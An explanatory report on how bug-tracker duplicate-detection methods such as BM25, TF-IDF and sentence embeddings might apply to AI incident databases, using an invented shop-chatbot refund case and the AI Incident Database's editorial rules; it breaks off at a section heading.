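# Detecting duplicate AI incident reports that carry screenshots or transcripts: what bug-tracker methods offer

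## Why AI incident databases receive the same failure many times

An AI incident database is a public archive of events in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. The idea comes from aviation and computer security, where shared records of past failures have existed for decades. McGregor (2020) introduced the best-known example, the AI Incident Database, in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because there was no shared record of them. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Here, a report is one source document about a failure, such as a news article, a social media post or a user's submission. An incident is the event itself, and one incident may have many reports.

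Software engineers faced the problem of repeated reports much earlier, in bug trackers such as Bugzilla, Jira and GitHub's issue pages, where software projects list their known defects. Someone who finds a defect fills in a form with a title, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the software version. Many people attach a screenshot or a stack trace, which lists the functions that were active when the software crashed. Popular software gets several reports of the same defect because users often don't search before they file, and those who do may search for the wrong words. For example, one user might file "Save button does nothing" and another "Lost two hours of work after the update" about the same defect. A developer who recognizes this marks the later report as a duplicate and links it to the earlier one, which becomes the master report. Discussion then continues in one place, and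 one fix resolves both reports. Finding the master by hand is slow in a large project, so researchers have spent some twenty years building tools that suggest likely candidates.

An incident database groups reports under one record, much as a bug tracker groups them under a master report. But the incident record describes an event, whereas the master report describes a defect.

There are now enough reports for this to matter. The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports on 14 May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST. Incident numbers had reached about 1,500 around then, judging by the range that Atherton (2026) gave for the 148 incidents added between May and July, so the average incident had about four reports. By mid-November the newest number on the database's front page was 1828. These numbers are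 identifiers, and the count of live records will be a little lower because editors retire a number when they merge two records. Some incidents have far more than four reports. In 2020 the record for the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes already had 18, and McGregor expected thousands once the public could submit.

### How one failure turns into many reports

Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop does not offer, and the customer posts a screenshot. Other people repost it with their own jokes or complaints, and some crop it first. A technology site writes an article about the screenshot, which larger outlets rewrite and smaller ones reprint. The shop apologises, which prompts more coverage, and months later a consumer lawyer cites the case in a column about chatbots and contracts. A well-meaning reader could submit any of these posts or articles to a database, and the people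 who wrote them had no reason to use the same words as each other.

Actual cases are often smaller and take longer to be recorded. One record in the AI Incident Database, with three reports, concerns a couple who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan. It reportedly gave them the wrong time for the last ropeway, and they were stuck at the top. The incident is dated September 2025, but its number, 1635, is higher than any the database had assigned by the end of July 2026, so the delay was at least ten months. Atherton describes such delays as normal, since editors add records from older reporting as well as records of recent events. A tool that looks for duplicates only among the most recently added reports would therefore miss many.

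McGregor gave three reasons for keeping several reports under one incident. They preserve disagreement about what happened, their number is a rough sign of public interest, and their varied wording makes it more likely that a later searcher will find the record. But it is hard to tell which reports describe the same incident.

Two reports of the same wrong answer may also come from different people on different days, because chatbots serve millions of people and the same system can fail many of them in nearly the same way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls this "multiplicity" and notes that even a small probability of a made-up answer can affect thousands of users.

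### How the AI Incident Database takes in a report

Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review the submissions. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the process. The submission form asks for the source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text, and has a field for an existing incident number. Before filling in that field, an editor searches the incident summaries and the pages for the companies and people involved. The editor also searches for the names of systems, places and court cases, alternate spellings, and any distinctive phrase in the source.

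If a source concerns an event already on file, the editor enters that incident's number and the source joins the existing record. If the event is new and qualifies, the editor leaves the incident number blank and a new incident is created. An editor who cannot tell should keep the report and ask for editorial review rather than guess. Later articles, lawsuits and regulators' responses about the same event all go on its existing record. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an inquiry into the obstruction. The notice of that inquiry goes on the record of the original incident. A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms may count as a "variant".

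Matching reports by hand depends on an editor thinking of the right search. McGregor predicted in 2020 that matching new submissions to old incidents would need better tools. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) describes one such tool, built by three students at Oregon State University. The program reads the text on the submission form and lists the incidents closest to it in meaning. To test it, the students removed reports from the database one at a time and had the program match each to its incident. It was right about 94% of the time.

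That is a strong result for news articles, but there is reason to doubt that it extends to chatbot screenshots. Broce and colleagues found that the program was less accurate on short texts and gave unintuitive results for inputs of a few sentences. The form gave no suggestions for text below 256 characters. A typical post about a chatbot failure is one line of comment above a picture. A program that reads only the text field misses the words that would identify the failure, because they are in the picture.

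### Databases fed by news and by posts

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which hardly relies on submissions. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, a hazard being an event that could plausibly lead to harm. It draws on Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, which completes a first round of duplicate detection before the OECD receives them.

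The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a second round. Language models discard the clusters that involve no AI incident or hazard and summarize the rest. The system compares each new summary with existing ones and selects the ten closest. Another language model then decides whether the new event belongs with any of the ten. If not, the system opens a new record.

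The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. The monitor's front page seems to offer an example. It carried a record dated 2 December 2026 for Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which dates from 2025. The new element was that the books included a Croatian novelist's work. AI Incident Database editors attach this kind of follow-up coverage to an existing record by hand.

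Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts mix up how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. The gap between 19,565 and 1,828 therefore doesn't measure a difference in how much harm each database has found. An unrecognised duplicate distorts the count further by raising it when nothing new has happened except publicity.

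Some collections start from social media posts instead, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has done with X. No journalist has established who was involved or when, and no news service has clustered the posts. The same picture can appear dozens of times under different captions, so of the three kinds of collection, this one has the most to gain from methods that compare images.

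### Screenshots, transcripts and share links

A screenshot keeps the exact words in the visible window, the layout, and sometimes the name of the product. It leaves out anything above or below that window, including earlier messages that may have steered the chatbot towards its answer. Often the date and the model version are missing too. Screenshots are also easy to fake, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking one. Atherton and McGregor accept a first-hand social media post as the founding source for an incident when there is no other direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it, but they advise against screenshots and reposts "with no recoverable provenance".

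A pasted transcript is the conversation as plain text, which can be any length and which a database can search. But the person who pastes it chooses where it begins and ends, and can alter a sentence without leaving a trace. Pasting usually removes pictures and formatting. People who retype the text from a screenshot make small errors, so two transcripts of the same conversation may not match letter for letter.

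A share link is a public web address where a chatbot provider displays a conversation at the user's request. It is the best evidence of the three that the exchange took place, because the page comes from the provider and normally shows everything up to the moment of sharing. However, the user's standing instructions, or facts the chatbot retained from earlier conversations, can shape an answer without appearing on the page. If the user deletes the link, the report points to an empty page unless somebody saved a copy.

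One conversation may reach a database as a screenshot, a transcript and a link. An editor who sees all three side by side can match them in a minute, but a program first needs a common basis for comparing them.

### Comparing reports by number

That common basis is a list of numbers, called a vector. The simplest way to turn a text into a vector is to count words. If we count "ropeway", "hours" and "stranded", a report that contains the first twice, the second once and the third not at all becomes (2, 1, 0), and one that contains each word once becomes (1, 1, 1). A third report, headlined "Hikers stuck on mountain after trusting AI", may describe the same evening without using any of the three words, so counting them cannot connect it to the others. Newer methods, including the one Broce and colleagues used, pass the text through a neural network that produces hundreds of numbers. Training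 leads the network to produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings, even when the wording differs.

Images work in much the same way. If you divide a screenshot into four squares and score each one's brightness from 0 to 9, a white page with one dark block might become (9, 9, 1, 9). A slightly darker copy gives (8, 8, 1, 8), nearly the same pattern, but a crop that moves the dark block into another square gives (9, 1, 9, 9). Neural networks for images also produce hundreds of numbers, and a good network's numbers change much less under a crop than the numbers from this crude grid.

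Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The recipe is to multiply the numbers pair by pair, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. For (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the numerator is 3 and the denominator is √5 × √3, so the score is about 0.77. Two lists in the same proportions score 1, so a report that contains its full text twice still scores 1 against a report that contains it once. In the image example, the darker copy scores above 0.99 against the original, and the crop scores 0.74.

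The program treats two reports as a match when their score is at or above a threshold. Suppose one pair of reports about the same incident scores 0.95, another such pair scores 0.62, and a pair about two different incidents scores 0.80. No threshold classifies all three pairs correctly. A threshold of 0.90 misses the second pair, and a threshold of 0.60 catches it but also wrongly matches the third. The AI Incident Database has an adjustable threshold in a tool that looks for companies and people listed twice under similar names. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to merge two entries based on the percentage score alone.

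Many tools show an editor a ranked list of possible matches instead of deciding whether a report is a duplicate. These tools are usually measured by recall@k, the share of queries with at least one correct match among the first k suggestions. Suppose ten new reports each have a match in the database. If the match comes first for six of them, recall@1 is 60%, and if it is among the first five for eight of them, recall@5 is 80%. The measure covers only reports that have a match. The 94% that Broce and colleagues obtained has the same limit, because every report in their test belonged to an incident already in the database, so it doesn't show how an editor would learn that a report is new.

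Bug-tracker researchers have used all of these tools, first on text and later on text with screenshots. Which of their methods also work on AI failure reports that include a screenshot or transcript, and where do they fail because a chatbot conversation is a different kind of evidence from a software crash?

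## What counts as a duplicate: the same evidence, the same event or the same fault

People who run bug trackers use the word "duplicate" differently from people who run incident databases. Two reports may show the same evidence, which here means that both draw on one conversation with a chatbot. They may describe the same event, a particular occasion when somebody was harmed or nearly harmed. Or they may reveal the same fault, the underlying cause of the failure, which can produce it again. In simple cases all three hold at once, so there is no need to specify which is meant.

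### Six invented reports

Take the shop chatbot again, with some invented details. A customer asks whether she can return a coat that is on sale. The chatbot promises a full refund within 60 days, so she buys the coat for £90. When she brings it back the shop refuses, because its policy excludes sale items. Six reports follow, also invented:

- **A.** The customer posts a screenshot of the promise and describes the refusal.
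- **B.** A stranger crops the screenshot and reposts it with a joke about small print.
- **C.** The customer publishes the share link to her conversation.
- **D.** A news article quotes two lines of the conversation and adds a statement from the shop.
- **E.** A week later another customer posts a screenshot of his own conversation. The chatbot made him the same promise about a pair of boots, and the shop kept his £70.
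- **F.** A reader retypes the question from A's screenshot, gets the same promise and posts the result. She buys nothing.

A, B, C and D come from one conversation, and E and F each come from a separate one, so there are three conversations. There are two harmful events, the coat and the boots, because F's author lost nothing. There is probably one fault, but nobody outside the shop can be sure because they can't see why the chatbot answered as it did.

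| Compared with A | Same conversation? | Same event? | Same fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the cropped repost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C, the share link | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D, the news article | Yes, two lines of it | Yes | Yes |
| E, the boots | No | No | Probably |
| F, the retyped question | No | No | Probably |

F is the difficult one for software because its text may match A's almost word for word. A program that compares wording could rank F as closer to A than D is, even though D is about the coat and F isn't.

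Reports of one conversation can concern different events, and reports of one event can concern different faults, though the table might suggest otherwise. A newspaper might illustrate its story about the boots with A's screenshot because that screenshot is easier to read. A program that compares images would then match the story to the coat incident. One conversation can also contain two faults. If the chatbot had gone on to show the customer a stranger's home address, one person might post the screenshot to complain about the refund and another to complain about the address.

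Programmers have the same problem with code. *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for bugs, uses a language model to judge whether two bug records describe the same defect. Each record includes the code around the defect, and the model's instructions state that two separate defects in one function can come with identical code. Reports of the same event may also not share evidence. A court filing about the coat, for example, might describe the dispute without quoting the chatbot. Finding copies of a conversation is therefore a separate task, which a later section covers.

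### Bug trackers group by fault

Developers want to repair the software, so it makes sense to group reports that a single repair would settle. *Debt-Prone Bugs* (2017) defines a duplicate as a new bug report with the same root cause as an existing one, the master. This includes a second report of the same failure and a report of a different failure with the same cause. Suppose the shop's chatbot reads from an outdated policy page that is wrong about both delivery charges and refunds. A complaint about delivery and a complaint about a refund may have no words, picture or event in common, but correcting the page would settle both.

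*PROBE* applies a strict version of this test. Two records are duplicates only if one fix resolves both because they describe the same flaw. Records of related flaws, or of different flaws in the same function, don't qualify.

Security specialists count in a similar way. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software that an attacker can exploit. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign catalogue numbers should consider whether two vulnerabilities are "independently fixable". The older *CVE Counting Rules* from MITRE, the non-profit that helps to run the programme, explains that a bug is independently fixable if a programmer could write a change that repairs only that bug, even if nobody repairs the bugs separately in practice. If one error occurs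 only when another does, the current rules treat the pair as one vulnerability.

Mozilla defines duplicates more narrowly than *Debt-Prone Bugs* does. *BMO/UserGuide/BugStatuses*, a guide for people who sort Mozilla's bug reports, reserves the status DUPLICATE for problems that are "exactly the same". For two different bugs with the same root cause, Mozilla asks for a link that records the dependency instead. The delivery and refund complaints would therefore stay separate but linked. The coat and boots reports would still merge, because the chatbot made the same false promise both times.

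The master report is also chosen with repair in mind. The earlier report usually becomes the master, but in *screening duplicate bugs*, an older guide for Mozilla volunteers, Richardson told them to prefer the report that was closer to a fix, even if it was newer. The choice didn't depend on how many people the bug had affected.

### The AI Incident Database groups by event

Atherton and McGregor give editors a sequence of decisions for each new source in version 2 of their guide, which dates from 1 October 2026:

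1. Search for an existing record.
2. If the source mainly adds information about an event already on file, attach it to that incident.
3. If it concerns a distinct event with the same system, substantially similar causes and similar harm, consider a variant.
4. If the event differs meaningfully in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm, create a new incident, and link it to the earlier one as a related incident where that is useful.
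5. If there is no qualifying event, classify the material as an issue or leave it out.

In this database, an issue is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or has not yet been detected. A related incident shares something meaningful with another, such as an actor, a campaign, a lawsuit or a response, but does not meet all the conditions for a variant. The link is not evidence of a common cause. Editors may also notice that two events merely resemble each other, but Atherton and McGregor treat this as an informal research observation that cannot replace a documented relationship.

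Under these rules, B, C and D all belong with A, but an editor doesn't have to keep all four. The guide encourages new reports that add material facts, a primary document, a formal response or a substantially different perspective, and B's joke adds none of these. D might well replace A as the baseline report, the source that establishes the incident, because Atherton and McGregor generally prefer an independent article with clear sourcing to a first-hand post, and the baseline need not be the earliest source.

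If the shop later refunds the coat, the refund is logged as a response in the same record. That refund would not help the customer with the boots. His loss is a separate event involving the same chatbot, the same kind of false promise and a similar harm, so E is a candidate for a variant, although in a bug tracker it would be an ordinary duplicate.

That result would change if the boots came from a different shop and nobody knew which company supplied either chatbot. Atherton and McGregor consider a related-incident link safer than a variant when the system behind one of the events is unknown or the mechanism differs substantially. Editors may also give a repeated event its own incident if merging it into an earlier one would hide distinct actors, places, institutional responses or historical significance. They should explain that choice in a note.

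### Campaigns and their parts

Some events contain other events. A coordinated disinformation campaign may involve thousands of posts, and the guide allows one record for the whole campaign if it is a bounded operation with common actors, tools, targets and aims. An episode within the campaign can also have its own record if it has something that someone would want to look up separately, such as a date, a victim or a consequence. The same report may support both records, which editors should link as related incidents. They should not create a record for every post, image or target.

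When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database, it already held both broad and narrow records. One covered Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine, and another covered a single deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake) of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.

This rule is awkward for a program that sorts each report into exactly one group, a practice that bug trackers encourage. When a user described several unrelated problems in one report and all of them were already on file, Richardson told volunteers to mark the report as a duplicate of the first problem. An incident database that followed this advice would attach an article about a campaign to whichever episode the journalist mentioned first.

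Other projects that count AI incidents have adopted similar rules. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures that involve AI agents, systems that act through software tools and other people's accounts. It combines all reports of one event and gives a campaign one record, however many files or web pages it involved. Merging 115 duplicates, nearly one in five of the 602 candidates, left 487 records.

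Their registry also accepts vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. A later attack on a known vulnerability gets its own record only if it has a distinct source and raises a separate question of actual harm. The 487 records therefore include both events and faults, so the total is not a count of either.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines records from three public databases into 9,001 incidents. Its instructions merge records that describe the same occurrence, one continuous episode by the same system and actor, or a response to either. They keep records separate if they describe different occurrences of the same kind, or the same harm by different actors. They also keep records separate in doubtful cases, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

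That reasoning is sound for a count of events. An editor who later notices a duplicate can merge it, but once two separate incidents have been merged into one record, nobody has a reason to look for the missing one. Such a merge does less harm in a bug tracker, where a developer who fixes the shared fault helps both users even if the tracker lists only one of their reports.

### Why the database introduced variants

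The original rules of the AI Incident Database did not account for repetition. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) illustrate the difficulty with at least nine reports the database had received about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. Editors had not accepted them as incidents because there was no known case of the system misidentifying someone. Classing the reports as issues would keep them in the database until such a case emerged.

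They then asked what would happen if every misidentification came to light. An editor who indexed each one as a separate incident would have to write it up, and each record would create more work for the people who investigate and classify incidents. McGregor and colleagues expected manual work on every event to overwhelm the staff quickly. But a database that recorded only the first misidentification would omit the rest.

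Their compromise was the variant, which would let editors collect later events under the first incident with less work on each, while keeping every event distinct. They expected the same approach to help with programs that generate text or images.

They proposed an identifier in the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT# so that people could cite a single variant. The namespace identifies the organisation that assigned the number, which at the time could only be AIID, for the AI Incident Database. If the coat were incident 5000, an invented number, the boots might be AIID:5000.1. A plain 5000 would still refer to the incident as first reported, so existing citations would remain valid. The namespace would also let databases in other countries number their own incidents and share them without confusion.

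In 2022 a variant had to share "the same causative factors" as the known incident, but under the current guide the factors need only be substantially similar. The looser standard is more realistic for editors who work from news articles and screenshots, but it makes a variant weaker evidence of a common fault than a duplicate in a bug tracker, where a developer may have traced both failures to the same line of code.

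### Why report F is not an incident

F's author has a screenshot proving that the chatbot made her a false promise, but that is not enough under the guide. Atherton and McGregor class an incorrect answer that no one relies on as usually an issue or a product error, unless a concrete harmful consequence follows. F shows none of the signs of harm they tell editors to look for with chatbots, such as reliance on the answer, exposure of private information, an unauthorised action or psychological injury.

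F isn't a near miss either. A near-harm event needs a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system that broke the chain. If F's author had been about to pay for a coat and a shop assistant had warned her that the chatbot was wrong, F could reasonably count as a near miss, but she never meant to buy anything. Having 500 other readers repeat her experiment would not change this. In their advice on service outages, Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to use scale as a substitute for harm.

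So F belongs among the issues, if the database keeps it at all. This rule is a default, and it has not always been followed. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in 2025 where chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, three of the 12 full matches were safety tests. These tests resemble F more than A, although their subject is far more serious. The form of the source matters too. If the journalist behind D had retyped the question to check the customer's story, the test would just be part of an article about the coat.

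Grouping by fault suits issues much better than incidents. An issue has no victim whose loss could disappear in a merge, and usually no event date that matters. The system and the way it can go wrong identify the issue. If a second reader repeats F's test the next day, a separate issue for her result would lengthen the list without recording a new hazard.

McGregor and colleagues based their distinction between issues and incidents on computer security, which separates a known weakness in web-server software (an issue) from the exposure of somebody's private data (an incident). The CVE Program's test, whether each flaw can be fixed independently, is therefore a natural starting point for deciding whether two issues are the same.

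### The case for counting by event

An event has a victim, a date and a response, so a record that merges the coat and boots cases loses one of each. The two customers might sue separately, and the shop might refund only one of them. A regulator would also want to know if the second sale came after the first complaint, because then the shop had a week's warning and left the chatbot running.

Grouping reports only by fault would also often require guesswork, because public reports can often establish that an event happened but seldom why. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders, such as a model's exact configuration, from facts that nobody can recover, for instance because logs were incomplete or destroyed.

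Counting by event takes editors' time, and it is often unclear where an event ends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between recording the whole affair as one umbrella event and recording a separate incident for each family.

It seems better to keep the coat and the boots in separate records, since each customer made a separate purchase and suffered a separate loss. But they could also be treated as one continuous episode, because the same chatbot gave customers false information for at least a week, and the rules of Allmendinger and colleagues would then join them. If there were 400 customers, keeping 400 records would be much harder to justify.

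Records also differ enormously in how many harms they cover. The search by Mengesha and colleagues found two full matches for 2024, which represented two harms, and 12 matches for 2025, which represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two records that summarised a widespread pattern, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The number of records grew sixfold and the estimated harms at least five-thousandfold, so neither count can substitute for the other. Kumar and colleagues give a similar warning about their registry, where a large attack and a single victim's loss each count as one record.

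### The case for counting by fault

Of the six invented reports, F may be the most useful to someone repairing the chatbot, because it shows that the failure can happen again and gives the question that triggers it. But the event-based record of the coat leaves F out.

Research on software supports grouping reports this way. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (2021) found that about 29% of the bugs developers could not reproduce were duplicates of already-fixed bugs. Better grouping would have spared developers from trying to reproduce them. Reports of the same fault can also supplement each other, since one user may attach a screenshot and another a stack trace. According to the study, however, existing tools might miss duplicates that have different symptoms but a common cause, and these are the ones a developer is least likely to spot unaided.

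Variants are also meant to help prevent future incidents. In the blog post that announced them, McGregor and colleagues wrote that they wanted to build large collections of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use to test new systems. Developers would get a hundred test questions from a hundred variants of the refund failure, but only one from a hundred news articles about the coat.

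The main drawback of grouping reports by fault is that somebody has to know what the fault is. For the refund, it could be the outdated policy page, the shop's instructions to the chatbot, or a general tendency of the underlying model to make up policies. The shop could correct its page, which would resolve the coat and boots cases but do nothing for other shops. The model's developer might reduce the tendency everywhere. Whether a similar failure at another shop has "the same fault" depends on which repair one has in mind, and a screenshot can't settle that. A later section examines what transcripts can show about a common cause.

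A product's faults can also change while its name stays the same. Atherton and McGregor caution researchers against assuming that a product named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. The shop could have switched models in the week between the coat case and the boots case without telling anyone.

A database can use more than one of these groupings. It can merge reports by event and link the events that seem to share a fault, which is roughly how variants work. Mozilla similarly keeps two bugs separate and records their common cause as a dependency. A third kind of link could connect copies of the same conversation, so that an editor could see that one copy adds nothing to another and still know where each came from.

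The distinction matters most when a program learns from past decisions. The duplicates that developers mark in a bug tracker include separate failures reported by different users, so a program that learns from them will tend to match the coat and the boots. The students at Oregon State avoided this problem by testing whether their program matched each report to its own incident. A program from a bug tracker could still be useful to an incident editor if it labelled its suggestion for E as a possible variant and not as a duplicate.

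## Matching reports written in different words

A customer who lost £90 on a coat and a journalist writing a headline about it will describe the loss in different words. This difference in wording between descriptions of the same thing is called the lexical gap, and it causes programs that match reports by shared words to miss duplicates. *Towards Understanding the Impacts of Textual Dissimilarity on Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Jahan and Rahman, 2022) cites earlier research that put the chance of two people using the same text for the same issue at only 10–15%. Bug-tracker researchers first tried to make better use of shared words, and later turned to neural networks that compare meanings.

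### Weighing the words that reports share

Consider three short reports, all invented:

- **Coat:** Chatbot promised refund on sale coat, shop refused
- **Jacket:** Store won't return money for discounted jacket despite chatbot guarantee
- **Robot:** Delivery robot tore coat and shop refused refund

The coat and jacket reports describe the same purchase, but once we drop small words such as "on" and "despite", they share only "chatbot". The robot report describes a different event but shares four words with the coat report. Each report has seven words left, so with plain word counts the cosine similarity is 1/7 (0.14) for the true match and 4/7 (0.57) for the false one.

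TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

weight = (times the word appears in the report) × log(N / n)

N is the number of reports in the database, and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports and we use base-10 logarithms.

| Reports containing the word | Words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | chatbot | 0.3 |
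| 100 | promised, sale, shop, refused, store, return, money, delivery, robot | 1 |
| 10 | refund, coat, discounted, jacket, guarantee, tore | 2 |

With these weights, the jacket report scores below 0.01 against the coat report and the robot report scores 0.72. The weighting makes the error worse because "coat" and "refund" are rare, while half the database contains "chatbot". Weighting helps when true duplicates share a rare word. Two reports that both mention a ropeway, for example, are probably duplicates.

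BM25 ("best matching 25") is a refinement of this idea that search engines have used for decades. For each word of a new report that also appears in an older one, it adds this amount to the older report's score:

rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

The rarity is a logarithm much like the one in TF-IDF, f is the number of times the word appears in the older report, L is that report's length and A is the average length. Jahan and Rahman used the common settings k = 1.5 and b = 0.75. With these settings, a word that appears once in a report of average length counts for its rarity. A word that appears ten times counts for 2.17 times its rarity, and more repetition cannot raise this above 2.5 times. In a report twice the average length, a word that appears once counts for only 0.69 times its rarity. A long article that keeps repeating "refund" therefore has a limited advantage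 over a short post that mentions it once.

BM25 still adds nothing to the score for a word that only one of the reports contains, so it too would rank the robot report above the jacket report. *LinkRank* (2026), a program that links software issues to the code changes that resolve them, uses BM25 but also compares meanings, to find matches that share few words.

### Comparing meanings

A sentence embedding is a vector that a neural network produces to represent a text. Developers can fine-tune the network by training it further on duplicates from a particular field.

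Philippi Rosane, Einer and colleagues, in *Evaluating Fine-tuning Approaches for Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, did this in 2025 with sets of three bug reports: a starting report, a known duplicate of it and an unrelated report. The training program calculates an error for each set:

error = max(0, distance to duplicate − distance to unrelated report + margin)

Suppose the coat report is 0.9 from the jacket report and 0.5 from the robot report, and the margin is 1. The error is 0.9 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.4. The program adjusts the network to reduce the error, which tends to pull the coat and jacket reports together and push the robot report away. The error reaches zero when the robot report is at least 1 farther from the coat report than the jacket report is.

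Incident databases have particular reason to be careful with this method, because it could give high scores to reports of separate events. A network that places "coat" near "jacket" will probably also place it fairly near "boots", since all three are clothes a customer might return. The second customer's complaint about his boots could then score almost as high as another account of the coat. Matching exact words works better for names, places and sums of money, so it makes sense to use both methods.

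One way to combine them is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only each report's position in the two lists:

combined score = 1 / (60 + position in list A) + 1 / (60 + position in list B)

A report ranked first by meaning but fortieth by BM25 scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026. A report ranked third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.032, so it places higher. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (2026), which also matches issues to code changes, achieved its highest recall by combining BM25 and sentence embeddings in this way.

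### How well this works on bug reports

Jahan and Rahman measured how much it matters when duplicate reports use different words. They collected 92,854 reports filed between 2017 and 2022 for the Eclipse programming environment, the Firefox browser and a group of mobile browser projects. For each pair of known duplicates, they calculated the cosine similarity of the texts three times, using single words, then two-word phrases, then three-word phrases. They called pairs "textually dissimilar" if they scored in the lowest quarter all three times, and "textually similar" if they scored in the highest quarter all three times.

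The study reports that 19–23% of duplicates are textually dissimilar, but that figure largely follows from its definition of dissimilar, which can't cover more than 25% of them. The similarity scores are more informative. The median for single words was between 0.05 and 0.07, so even a typical pair of duplicates had little vocabulary in common.

BM25 then searched for the duplicates in each group:

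| System | Recall@10, similar | Recall@10, dissimilar | Recall@100, similar | Recall@100, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 43.3% | 41.3% | 62.8% | 52.6% |
| Firefox | 39.9% | 26.6% | 57.6% | 46.7% |
| Mobile | 48.0% | 36.0% | 78.0% | 59.6% |

BM25 found fewer of the dissimilar duplicates than of the similar ones in all three systems, although the difference for Eclipse was not statistically significant. It also missed more than half of the similar ones when limited to ten suggestions, so the wording of the most dissimilar pairs explains only part of its failures. The gap between similar and dissimilar pairs was less obvious for a neural network that Jahan and Rahman trained on labelled pairs. When they retrained it with word vectors built from bug reports, it improved on dissimilar pairs but got worse on similar ones.

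They also read 150 pairs from each group to find out why the texts differed. About 45% of the dissimilar duplicates lacked steps to reproduce the bug, against 13% of the similar ones. This makes sense because two people who list the steps will usually name the same menus and buttons, but they may describe the resulting annoyance differently. For a chatbot failure, the closest equivalent to these steps is the question the user typed. If that question appears only in the screenshot, the post's text lacks the part most likely to match another report.

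Duplicates can differ in more than vocabulary, as one of their examples shows. A report about Firefox on Android said that the browser's toolbar should not hide when a page is too short to scroll. Its duplicate said that the marker for selected text appeared in the wrong place. The two reports shared three keywords, and a perfect thesaurus would not have brought them much closer, because they describe different symptoms of one fault. An editor who groups reports by event has less need to match pairs like these, so the lexical gap may be easier to close for accounts of a single event than results from bug trackers suggest.

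Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, asked whether the progress reported in earlier research would hold up in a more realistic test. Most earlier studies had used one collection of Bugzilla reports from 1998 to January 2014. Zhang and colleagues ran three leading methods on Eclipse and Mozilla reports from 2012–2014 and from 2018–2020. The results for the two periods differed significantly in five of the six comparisons. They then built a new test from six projects across Bugzilla, Jira and GitHub. They trained each method on the first two years of data and used it to search for duplicates in the third.

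REP, a method about ten years old, did best on most projects. It combines an extended version of BM25 with fields such as the product and software version, and learns from past duplicates how much weight to give each. Its recall@10 was on average 22.3% higher than that of SABD, the strongest of four neural methods. SABD did better on VSCode, Microsoft's code editor, which had 9,008 duplicate pairs for training, compared with 328 for the Hadoop data-processing project.

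Two of the neural methods had a further weakness. Their developers had tested them on ready-made pairs, where the program only has to decide whether two reports match. In practice, a new report has to be compared with thousands of others, nearly all of which don't match it. When Zhang and colleagues made both methods search through all the candidates, the methods did worse than the plain word search built into Bugzilla.

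REP's success also depended mainly on text. On Eclipse, its recall@10 fell from 72% to 57% without the descriptions and to 61% without the titles. Leaving out any one of the product, component and priority fields lowered recall by only a few points, so the lack of these fields in incident databases need not be a serious obstacle.

The neural methods in that study are now old, but newer embeddings have not solved the problem. Philippi Rosane and colleagues tested the popular embedding network all-mpnet-base-v2 on Eclipse, Firefox, NetBeans and OpenOffice. It placed 37% to 42% of a report's known duplicates among the first five suggestions. Fine-tuning on about 94,000 sets of three reports raised this by only one or two percentage points. Their measure is stricter than recall@5, since a program that finds one of three duplicates scores 33% rather than 100%. They also found pairs marked as duplicates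 whose descriptions seemed unrelated, so part of the shortfall may come from the labels.

### Asking a language model about a pair

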